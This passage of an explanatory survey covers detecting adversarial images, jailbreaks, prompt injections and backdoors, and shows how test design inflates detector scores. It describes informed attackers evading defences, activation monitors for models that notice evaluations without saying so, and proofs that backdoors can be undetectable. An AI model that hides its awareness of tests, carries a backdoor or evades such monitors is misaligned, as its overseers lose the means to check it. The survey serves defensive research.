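Small changes to an image can greatly change the explanation for a classifier's label without changing the label. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed this for several popular explanation methods, using changes that people could hardly see.

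This weakens the premise that ordinary inputs rarely show the trace, because a harmless image with an unchanged label can have an unusual explanation. However, Ghorbani and colleagues chose their alterations deliberately, and everyday noise is unlikely to have such large effects. Yang and colleagues are more hopeful because, in related work, models trained to resist adversarial examples also had more stable explanations. If the instability comes from the model rather than the explanation method, it may be a sign that the model is easy to fool.

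The third premise is weak too. Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 survey covers attacks on explanations as well as on answers. An informed attacker can sometimes change a model's answer while keeping the explanation normal-looking.

An explanation can also be stable and still be wrong about the model. Bhusal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and some attributions hardly changed. Such an attribution can't show what the network learned in training, and may only trace the outlines of objects in the picture. Some methods also give similar scores whichever class the model predicts, so an explanation for "parrot" might look much like one for "cat".

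### What a human reviewer can do with an attribution

Bhusal and colleagues asked security specialists to interpret explanations in their own fields. For one task, the researchers used seven attribution methods to explain why a model had flagged a sequence of ten computer log events as suspicious.

Three methods gave the highest score to the first event, a notice that the system was receiving a block of data. Others scored the same event as evidence against an attack. A specialist with over ten years of experience was surprised that it ranked highest and thought a message about a process ending should have come first. The specialist also asked how confident each method was, because it was hard to know which one to use without that information.

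In a second task, a specialist examined explanations for a classifier of malicious PDF files and would use only the methods that ranked the position of images first. That choice, though understandable, may select the wrong explanation, because agreement with expert knowledge is better evidence about the classifier than about the explanation. If the classifier relied on something irrelevant, such as the file's creation date, a correct explanation would look wrong to an expert.

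Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations of adversarial images low for both agreement with expert knowledge and practical usefulness. They interviewed very few people, but the disagreement between explanation methods doesn't depend on those interviews. A reviewer who sees only one heat map can't tell that another method would have highlighted a different part of the input.

### Attention and gradients in language models

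A language model contains many attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the available tokens. These weights are easy to record, but they don't fully explain the model's answer because later stages can amplify or ignore a head's output.

*Attention Tracker*, a 2024 detector for prompt injections, uses the weights to estimate whether the model is still attending to its original instruction. Its designers found that certain heads shift their attention from that instruction to the injected one. They picked out these heads using a few simple attacks. For a new input, the detector calculates

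focus = average over the chosen heads of (weight that the last token gives to the original instruction)

Suppose two attention heads give the instruction "summarise this page" weights of 0.6 and 0.5 when the page is harmless. The focus is the average of these weights, 0.55. If the page contains an instruction to praise ducks and the weights fall to 0.15 and 0.05, the focus falls to 0.10. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 then flags the page because its focus is below the threshold.

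The measurement takes little extra computation because the model already calculates these weights. Like the task-drift probe of Abdelnabi and colleagues, it can detect an injected instruction even when the instruction is harmless, but it might also flag a harmless page full of instructions.

GradSafe, another detector from 2024, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its input. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how training would change the weights to make that reply more likely. The paper found that harmful prompts, unlike harmless ones, produce similar changes in certain weights. GradSafe flags a new prompt if its changes are similar enough to a reference pattern from a few harmful prompts.

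With Llama 2, GradSafe did better on two standard datasets than Llama Guard, a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples. But it needs the model's weights and a gradient calculation for each prompt. It also detects harmful requests in general, so it might miss a harmless instruction hidden in a web page.

A reviewer learns little from either detector's output. A low focus score suggests that the model has been distracted, and a GradSafe alarm suggests that a prompt resembles known harmful ones. Researchers have therefore tried to translate activations into named concepts.

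### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into features that people may be able to name. It is based on the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

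The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations h from a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, and each a is the strength of one feature. Training penalises or limits the number of active features, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For a question about fireworks, the result might be 3 × "request for instructions" + 2 × "explosives" + 1 × "celebration", which is much easier to review than 4,096 numbers.

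In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, in which they tested whether these features help to detect harmful intent in prompts. They trained detectors on one collection of prompts and tried them on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used only the single best feature couldn't even fit its training data. A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

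One possible reason was that the autoencoder had learned from the wrong kind of text, but training it further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals also did worse on unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some information the detector needed. The features did help the researchers notice a shortcut in their training data.

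These results concern particular autoencoders and one kind of detection, but according to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use such features for other practical tasks, like lie detection, also generally failed to beat simpler methods. The names researchers give features can be misleading too. A feature named "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. A reviewer who trusted a label such as "explosives" could be misled in the same way.

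In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards practical problems on which it could measure progress.

Some security researchers still hope to build detectors from nameable concepts. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes GAVEL, a research project announced for the Black Hat security conference in 2026. GAVEL looks for activation patterns that correspond to simple elements, such as "create content" and "personal information", and combines them in logical rules. A rule for phishing might require several elements at once:

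alarm = "create content" AND "personal information" AND "impersonate a company"

The third element is an invented example. Security teams already share rules like this for detecting malicious software and network traffic, and a reviewer can see exactly which conditions an input met. However, the rule misses an attack if any one of the detectors misses its element. If each of the three catches its element 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule catches only 73% of the attacks. Requiring several elements should reduce false alarms, although a bank's real customer service emails could easily meet all three conditions.

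### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method describes activations in ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first takes the activations for one token and writes a description of them. The second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original activations.

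The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

A pair that always returns the average activations scores 0, and a perfect pair scores 1. If the average squared error is 0.3 and the average squared distance from the average activations is 1, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

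This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on summaries written by another model, and penalised large departures from normal writing. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

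The descriptions also had some causal connection to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to fit the edited description.

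In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Someone investigating a suspicious prompt might likewise use descriptions to form hypotheses, then check them by other means.

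The checks are necessary because the descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred across several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. A security reviewer could need the unreliable details, such as the account that would receive money under a hidden instruction, but can at least compare them with the prompt.

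Screening every input would also take a lot of computation. The first model writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 1,000-token prompt would take about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Sampling saves money but can miss a short attack. If a hidden instruction affects the activations of 10 tokens out of 2,000, a random sample of 50 has only about a 22% chance of including any of them. The researchers had a similar problem when they tested whether a model suspected that it was being evaluated. They described 50 tokens from each response, and in one scenario the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than reading the responses did. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside a written remark about being tested often showed no sign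 of it.

Anthropic developed the method to audit its own models, for example to find out whether a model has noticed a test without mentioning it. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such audits have become more urgent because newer models can solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning. Reading what they write may therefore catch fewer problems. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

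These monitors are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, which is a different task from recognising a malicious input. The two can overlap, since a model that has accepted an injected instruction may soon start to misbehave. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test whether their descriptions reveal jailbreaks or prompt injections, and they give no true-positive or false-positive rate for attacks. Their data included conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, but only as a comparison group in the study of whether models notice tests.

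They also suggest that a backdoored model may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if other methods can find the trigger in its activations. The description of a photo or prompt containing the trigger could then look entirely ordinary.

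## How the design of a test changes a detector's score

Two tests of the same detector can give very different scores, as Ma and Ye's results for AmI showed. The score depends on how strong the attacks are, which ordinary inputs the tester compares them with, and what the attackers know.

### Stronger attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten altered-image detectors from seven papers. They began with the easiest case for a defender, an attacker who doesn't know a detector is in place. But their attack was stronger than many of those in the original tests. It searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, whereas some designers had tested only against quick methods that alter the image in a single step. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported.

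Metzen and colleagues attached a detector to the inner layers of an image classifier. In the re-test, it caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. At those rates, if 1 image in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 alarm in 3,500 would be real. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train, so a better version may be possible.

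Another detector uses a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer, and rejects an image if any of them flags it. Its designers reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. In the re-test, that classifier caught 62% of attacks on handwritten digits and flagged 37% of ordinary digits. False alarms accumulated along the chain, and the full detector flagged 92% of ordinary digits.

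Grosse and colleagues' batch test needed only 50 altered digits to detect a standard attack. Against a stronger attack, it failed with 100 digits and found no significant difference on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images.

Kernel density did even worse on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the altered photos had a higher density than the originals. A detector that flags low densities would therefore tend to flag the originals first. Feinman and colleagues had found lower densities for altered images, but their attack kept altering each image well after the model's label for it had changed.

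Dropout uncertainty held up much better. It caught 75% of the stronger attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10.

### Image detectors side by side

A 2021 review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, compared eight image detectors under the same conditions, again with attackers who were unaware of the detectors. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but few other studies have tested so many kinds of detector against the same attacks. The table shows seven of the eight. Each cell gives the average share of attacks caught, then the average false-positive rate. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

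| Detector | What it examines | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with an uncertainty score | Density in feature space and stability under dropout | 53%, 2% | 46%, 4% | 31%, 2% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Arrangement of neighbours in feature space | 76%, 1% | 67%, 10% | 46%, 8% |
| NSS | Pixel statistics, with a classifier trained on attacks | 77%, 0% | 48%, 7% | 45%, 22% |
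| Feature squeezing | Stability when the image is simplified | 95%, 5% | 44%, 5% | 29%, 5% |
| MagNet | How well a network can rebuild the image | 79%, 0.2% | 10%, 0.8% | 1%, 0.9% |
| SFAD | Confidence of extra classifiers on inner layers | 90%, 11% | 52%, 11% | 35%, 16% |
| NIC | Unusual activations within and between layers | 99.8%, 10% | 79%, 10% | 100%, 10% |

Every detector except NIC did worse on photographs than on digits. NIC caught the most attacks, but it flagged one ordinary image in ten, while MagNet flagged fewer than one in a hundred. The table therefore can't show which would do better at the same false-positive rate. NIC's perfect score on Tiny ImageNet is surprising enough to need an independent check.

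The averages don't show how much each detector's score varied between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the kernel density detector caught 99.9% of images from a strong multi-step attack, and feature squeezing caught 0.2%. On a much fainter variant, feature squeezing caught 76% and the kernel density detector caught 52%. A researcher who tested only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which detector works better on the other.

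The detectors' ranking also changed with the attacker's access to the classifier. The figures in the table are for attackers who knew all of the classifier's weights. Against attackers who could only submit images and see the results, SFAD's average on CIFAR-10 rose from 52% to 93%, while NIC's fell from 79% to 58%.

### The blank borders of handwritten digits

One of the ten detectors in the 2017 re-test seemed to have found a real difference between ordinary and altered images. It used principal component analysis, which orders the directions in which a set of images varies, from most variation to least. Spectral signatures uses the first direction, but this detector used the last ones, where altered digits had unusually large values.

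Carlini and Wagner confirmed the difference and traced it to how the collection, MNIST, was made. Its creators centred each digit on a larger blank square, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 of the 784 directions consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the total variance. A typical attack changes pixels all over the image, including the border, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still blank. A harmless scan with a slightly grey margin would presumably have set it off too.

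The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the whole frame. Several other detectors that did well on MNIST's digits also failed on CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner advise researchers never to rely on MNIST alone.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers who train a probe usually mix several collections of prompts and hold back some of the prompts for testing, so every collection appears in both the training and the test data. If one collection contains only harmless company emails and another contains only attempts to extract a password, the probe can get the right answer by recognising accidental features of the collection a prompt came from.

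For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract secrets. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and tested them in two ways:

1. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher mixes all the data, divides it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, until each part has served as the test.
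2. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on every dataset except one and tests on the one left out, until each dataset has had its turn.

| Model | AUC with mixed data | AUC with one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the chance of a random ordinary prompt scoring above a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, which is 22 times as high.

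The effect was larger on some datasets. With Llama, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it didn't. Accuracy on attempts to extract a password fell from 99.5% to 79%. On another dataset, it fell only from 98% to 97%.

Results varied widely even between datasets of the same kind. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in one unseen dataset, AdvBench, but 43% in another, HarmBench. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in the output of an agent's tools, but the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. An average over datasets is therefore a poor predictor of how a probe will do on one kind of input.

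Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, which makes it especially easy to infer the label from the source. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because accuracy on five more evenly mixed datasets was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

### Shortcuts and failed remedies

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin trained linear classifiers on features from sparse autoencoders and checked how much of each feature's weight remained when each dataset was left out:

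retention of feature j = smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 when the classifier trains on all the data, and 0.3 when it trains without the Enron emails. Its retention is then at most 0.15. Fomin called a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, the share of shortcuts would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

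Deleting all the shortcuts identified on Llama changed the average AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't attribute the fall in AUC to the shortcuts.

Fomin also tried seven remedies, and none closed the gap. The three that gave more weight to under-represented datasets or types of attack lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 points. Balancing the numbers of attacks and harmless prompts made no difference. Training a network to conceal which dataset a prompt came from raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the results varied between runs. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

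The remaining remedy was to remove the 16 directions in feature space that best revealed which dataset a prompt came from. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Detection improved by 21 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Some of the directions that identify the dataset also seem to help identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete the information about datasets and keep the information about attacks.

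### Detectors trained by someone else

An operator who downloads a finished detector can't leave a dataset out of its training, and often doesn't know what the developer trained it on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 such detectors of prompt injections on three datasets. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work, and the detectors screened the output of the agents' tools. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without any attack.

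The table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Sheltron | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% |

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it only on attacks absent from that training data, but these came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

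Training on the wording of an attack helped much less. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs with those attacks and 56% of the outputs with the nine that were not in its training data. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the three tests. But Horizon-Labs' developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, so the form of its training inputs matched that of the two agent tests.

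The detectors ranked more consistently across AgentDojo and τ-bench by false-positive rate (rank correlation 0.67) than by attacks caught (0.28). But false-positive rates on ordinary prose did not reliably predict those on tool outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. At its default threshold, it flagged 30% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 60% of the tasks because a task usually involves several outputs.

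### Thresholds and real users

A threshold set on curated prompts may not suit prompts from real users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a language model's activations or gradients, on four small models and 12 families of jailbreak. One detector, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, follows a prompt's path through the model's layers. When its threshold was set to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model.

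Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but many attacks then got through. On Llama 2, the average share of attacks caught across the 12 families fell from 97% to 57%. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the share was 12.5%. None of the four detectors averaged more than 42% at that target on any model, even though their average AUCs reached 0.96.

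On Llama 2, the path detector had an AUC of 0.94 for one family of jailbreaks, but the share it caught depended heavily on the threshold. It caught 11% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of ordinary prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks had scores in a narrow band just below the first threshold, which can't be seen from the AUC alone.

The detector also compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, and the choice of these had a large effect. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with examples resembling attacks the detector had missed. On Llama 3, the share of those attacks it caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both figures, from 44% to 32% for the targeted attacks and from 47% to 10% for the average of the others.

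In the published version, a random seed determines which reference prompts the detector uses. Tehabsim and colleagues ran it with about 50 seeds per model. The published seeds gave the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers don't speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results for several sets of reference prompts.

The permitted false-positive rate can also change which detector looks better. At 0.4%, Fomin's probe on Llama caught 21% of prompt injections hidden in other material, while Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier from Meta, caught 37%. At 3%, the probe caught 60% and another Meta classifier, Llama Guard, caught 27%.

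When a language model acts as the detector, its instructions also affect its score. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B. The model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, depending on the version, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

### What secrecy buys

All these results are for attackers who did not try to avoid the detector. In the 2017 re-test, attackers who knew about the detectors could evade all ten. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models against informed attackers. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

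Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, even if its operator tries to keep it secret. This convention goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, and the reason for it is that a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked password. Nasr and colleagues follow it to measure the strength of the defence itself rather than how well its owner keeps a secret.

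Keeping a test secret can still help a little. One of the 12 defences relied on a hidden test. Attacks on it succeeded 95% of the time when the attackers knew about the test and 76% of the time when they didn't. These figures come from one defence and one model, so the benefit could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Hiding only part of a detector may help even less. In the 2017 re-test, attackers who knew a detector's type could often evade it without knowing its trained parameters.

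Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. A test with published jailbreaks is reasonably realistic for attackers who only copy a jailbreak from a forum. Liu describes the detection rates from such a test as upper bounds on the rates against more determined attackers.

### What a sound test reports

According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), most tests of prompt-injection detectors report a single overall score on data from the same source as the training data. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is more useful. Carlini and Wagner suggested a false-positive rate of 1% in 2017, and a busy service may need an even lower one.

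Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many ordinary inputs. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n independent inputs. If its real false-positive rate is f, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for f:

f ≈ 3/n

If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 benign inputs, its false-positive rate could still be about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 benign inputs without a false alarm.

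The tester should also set the threshold before the test, using different data. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless inputs used to measure the false-positive rate, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. The test should use inputs like those the service receives, and the report should state the measured false-positive rate, which may be far from the target.

Some of the harmless inputs in a test should be easy to mistake for attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three tests on unfamiliar data, and the harmless prompts in one of them contain wording typical of attacks. Separate results for each test and each family of attack show weaknesses that an average would hide.

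A tester can check whether a detector has merely learned to recognise its sources by leaving whole datasets out of training and looking for overlap with the training data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that does this, removes duplicates between datasets and keeps one threshold throughout. The evaluation shows whether a threshold chosen on some datasets still works on another.

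A test report should also say what the attackers knew and how hard they tried. A useful result, with invented figures, might read: "With a threshold fixed beforehand, the detector flagged 0.9% of 20,000 harmless customer messages. It caught 85% of machine-generated attack suffixes and 40% of role-play jailbreaks from datasets it was not trained on. Attackers who knew how it worked got past it 70% of the time." An operator could use these figures to estimate daily false alarms and decide which attacks need another defence.

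## Proved limits on detection

Even a sound test covers only the attacks someone has tried. A mathematical proof can cover every possible attack of a certain kind, but it applies only where its definitions and assumptions fit.

### Detecting and classifying altered images

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, although the classifier may be extremely slow. This limits how much easier detection can be than correct classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an altered photo of a cat, while a robust classifier still has to answer "cat".

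To state this precisely, let x be an ordinary image with the correct label y. The attacker may replace it with any image x̂ within a distance ε of x. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any brightness value, so ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. A classifier f has to give every image a label. Its robust risk is the share of images for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong label:

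robust risk = P[f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ within ε of x]

A detector g, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also answer "reject". Rejecting an altered image counts as a success, so the definition becomes

robust risk with rejection = P[g(x) ≠ y, or g(x̂) is neither y nor "reject" for some x̂ within ε of x]

Rejecting the unaltered image x counts as a failure, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk.

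The theorem states that a detector with robust risk β at distance ε yields a classifier with robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

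Suppose the detector is robust on a photo x of a cat. It then labels x "cat" and gives no other label to any image within ε. An attacker alters the photo to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be "cat". If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an acceptable image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. The search might find some other image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

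distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′, and x′ is within ε of the original photo, so the label of x′ must also be "cat". The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε.

The same rule applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver gets something like 010 and can tell that an error occurred. The receiver corrects the error by picking the nearer valid message, which works only if noise flipped a single bit. In Tramèr's proof, ordinary images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

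Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves the cat photo a distance of ε. The image halfway between the original and the altered photo is within ε/2 of both, so the robust classifier labels it "cat". If the classifier gives the altered photo any other label, the detector rejects it. However, the detector also rejects ordinary photos on which the classifier is correct but not robust.

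Both constructions are slow because they search a huge space of images, and no known method can do this efficiently when the detector or classifier is a neural network.

Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust. The obstacle seems to be a lack of training data. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can already make a classifier fully robust on its training images, but much of that robustness disappears on new ones. The construction needs no data beyond what the detector was trained on, so the resulting classifier would be a breakthrough even if it were too slow to run.

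### What published detectors implied

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. In the first, a team announces a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Other researchers would be suspicious, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. In the second, a team announces a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, counting rejections as successes. By the theorem, this detector could be turned into a classifier as robust as the first team's, though possibly a slower one, yet the second claim sounds more plausible.

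He then applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many of their designers had reported only false-positive and false-negative rates, so he used a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had an ordinary error rate of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks and flagged up to 20% of ordinary images, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at half the distance.

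Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known at the time, mostly by a wide margin. The table shows five of them, all described in earlier sections.

| Detector | Images | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues' tests | Handwritten digits | At least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
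| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | At least 67% | 54% |

Again, the most likely explanation is that the designers had tested against weak or fixed attacks. One test on digits even permitted changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore turn a 3 into an ordinary 8, which a detector would have no basis for flagging.

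Classifiers have improved since then. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Its CIFAR-10 model was still the most robust of the 98 compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It classified 93.6% of unaltered photos correctly, about six percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. These robust accuracies were measured against a standard set of four attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them.

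By Tramèr's theorem, a CIFAR-10 detector with robust accuracy above 75.28% at 16/255 would imply a classifier with record robust accuracy at 8/255. The old Mahalanobis result still fails this check because it implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and today's best classifier doesn't reach that accuracy even at the easier distance of 8/255.

For some defences, designers can prove a minimum robust accuracy instead of estimating it from attacks. The theory and results for these defences agree closely. One such classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37% at 8/255.

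### Attacks and detectors outside the theorem

The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some natural measures don't. For example, suppose the size of a change is the area of the smallest rectangular patch that covers all the changed pixels. Adding a small sticker in one corner of a photo is a small change, and so is adding another in the opposite corner. But a patch that covers both stickers has to cover the whole photo, so the combined change is much larger than the sum of the two. The proof therefore doesn't apply to stickers measured this way.

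Jailbreaks and prompt injections are further from the theorem's setting. Someone writing a jailbreak usually doesn't start from an ordinary prompt with a known correct answer, and can make the jailbreak as long and strange as the system allows. Without an original input or a limit on the changes, ε is undefined.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. A photo counts as a failure if even one permitted change gets past the detector, however hard that change is to find. A detector could stop nearly all the altered photos that people send and still have a robust accuracy of zero. The theorem doesn't limit average performance against attackers who are unaware of the detector, which is what AUCs usually measure. It also doesn't rule out a fast detector for a problem that has no fast robust classifier.

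### Backdoors that are impossible to find

Proofs of limits on backdoor detection use ideas from cryptography. Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Their proofs typically show that no efficient algorithm can do a task if some well-studied mathematical problem is hard.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few minor details of an application so that the model approves it. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but it also wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

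Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. They proved two main results:

- If the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since finding the primes from their product seems to be hard.
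- For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the bank can inspect every weight and all the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure but tampers with its random numbers. This requires the hardness of either certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

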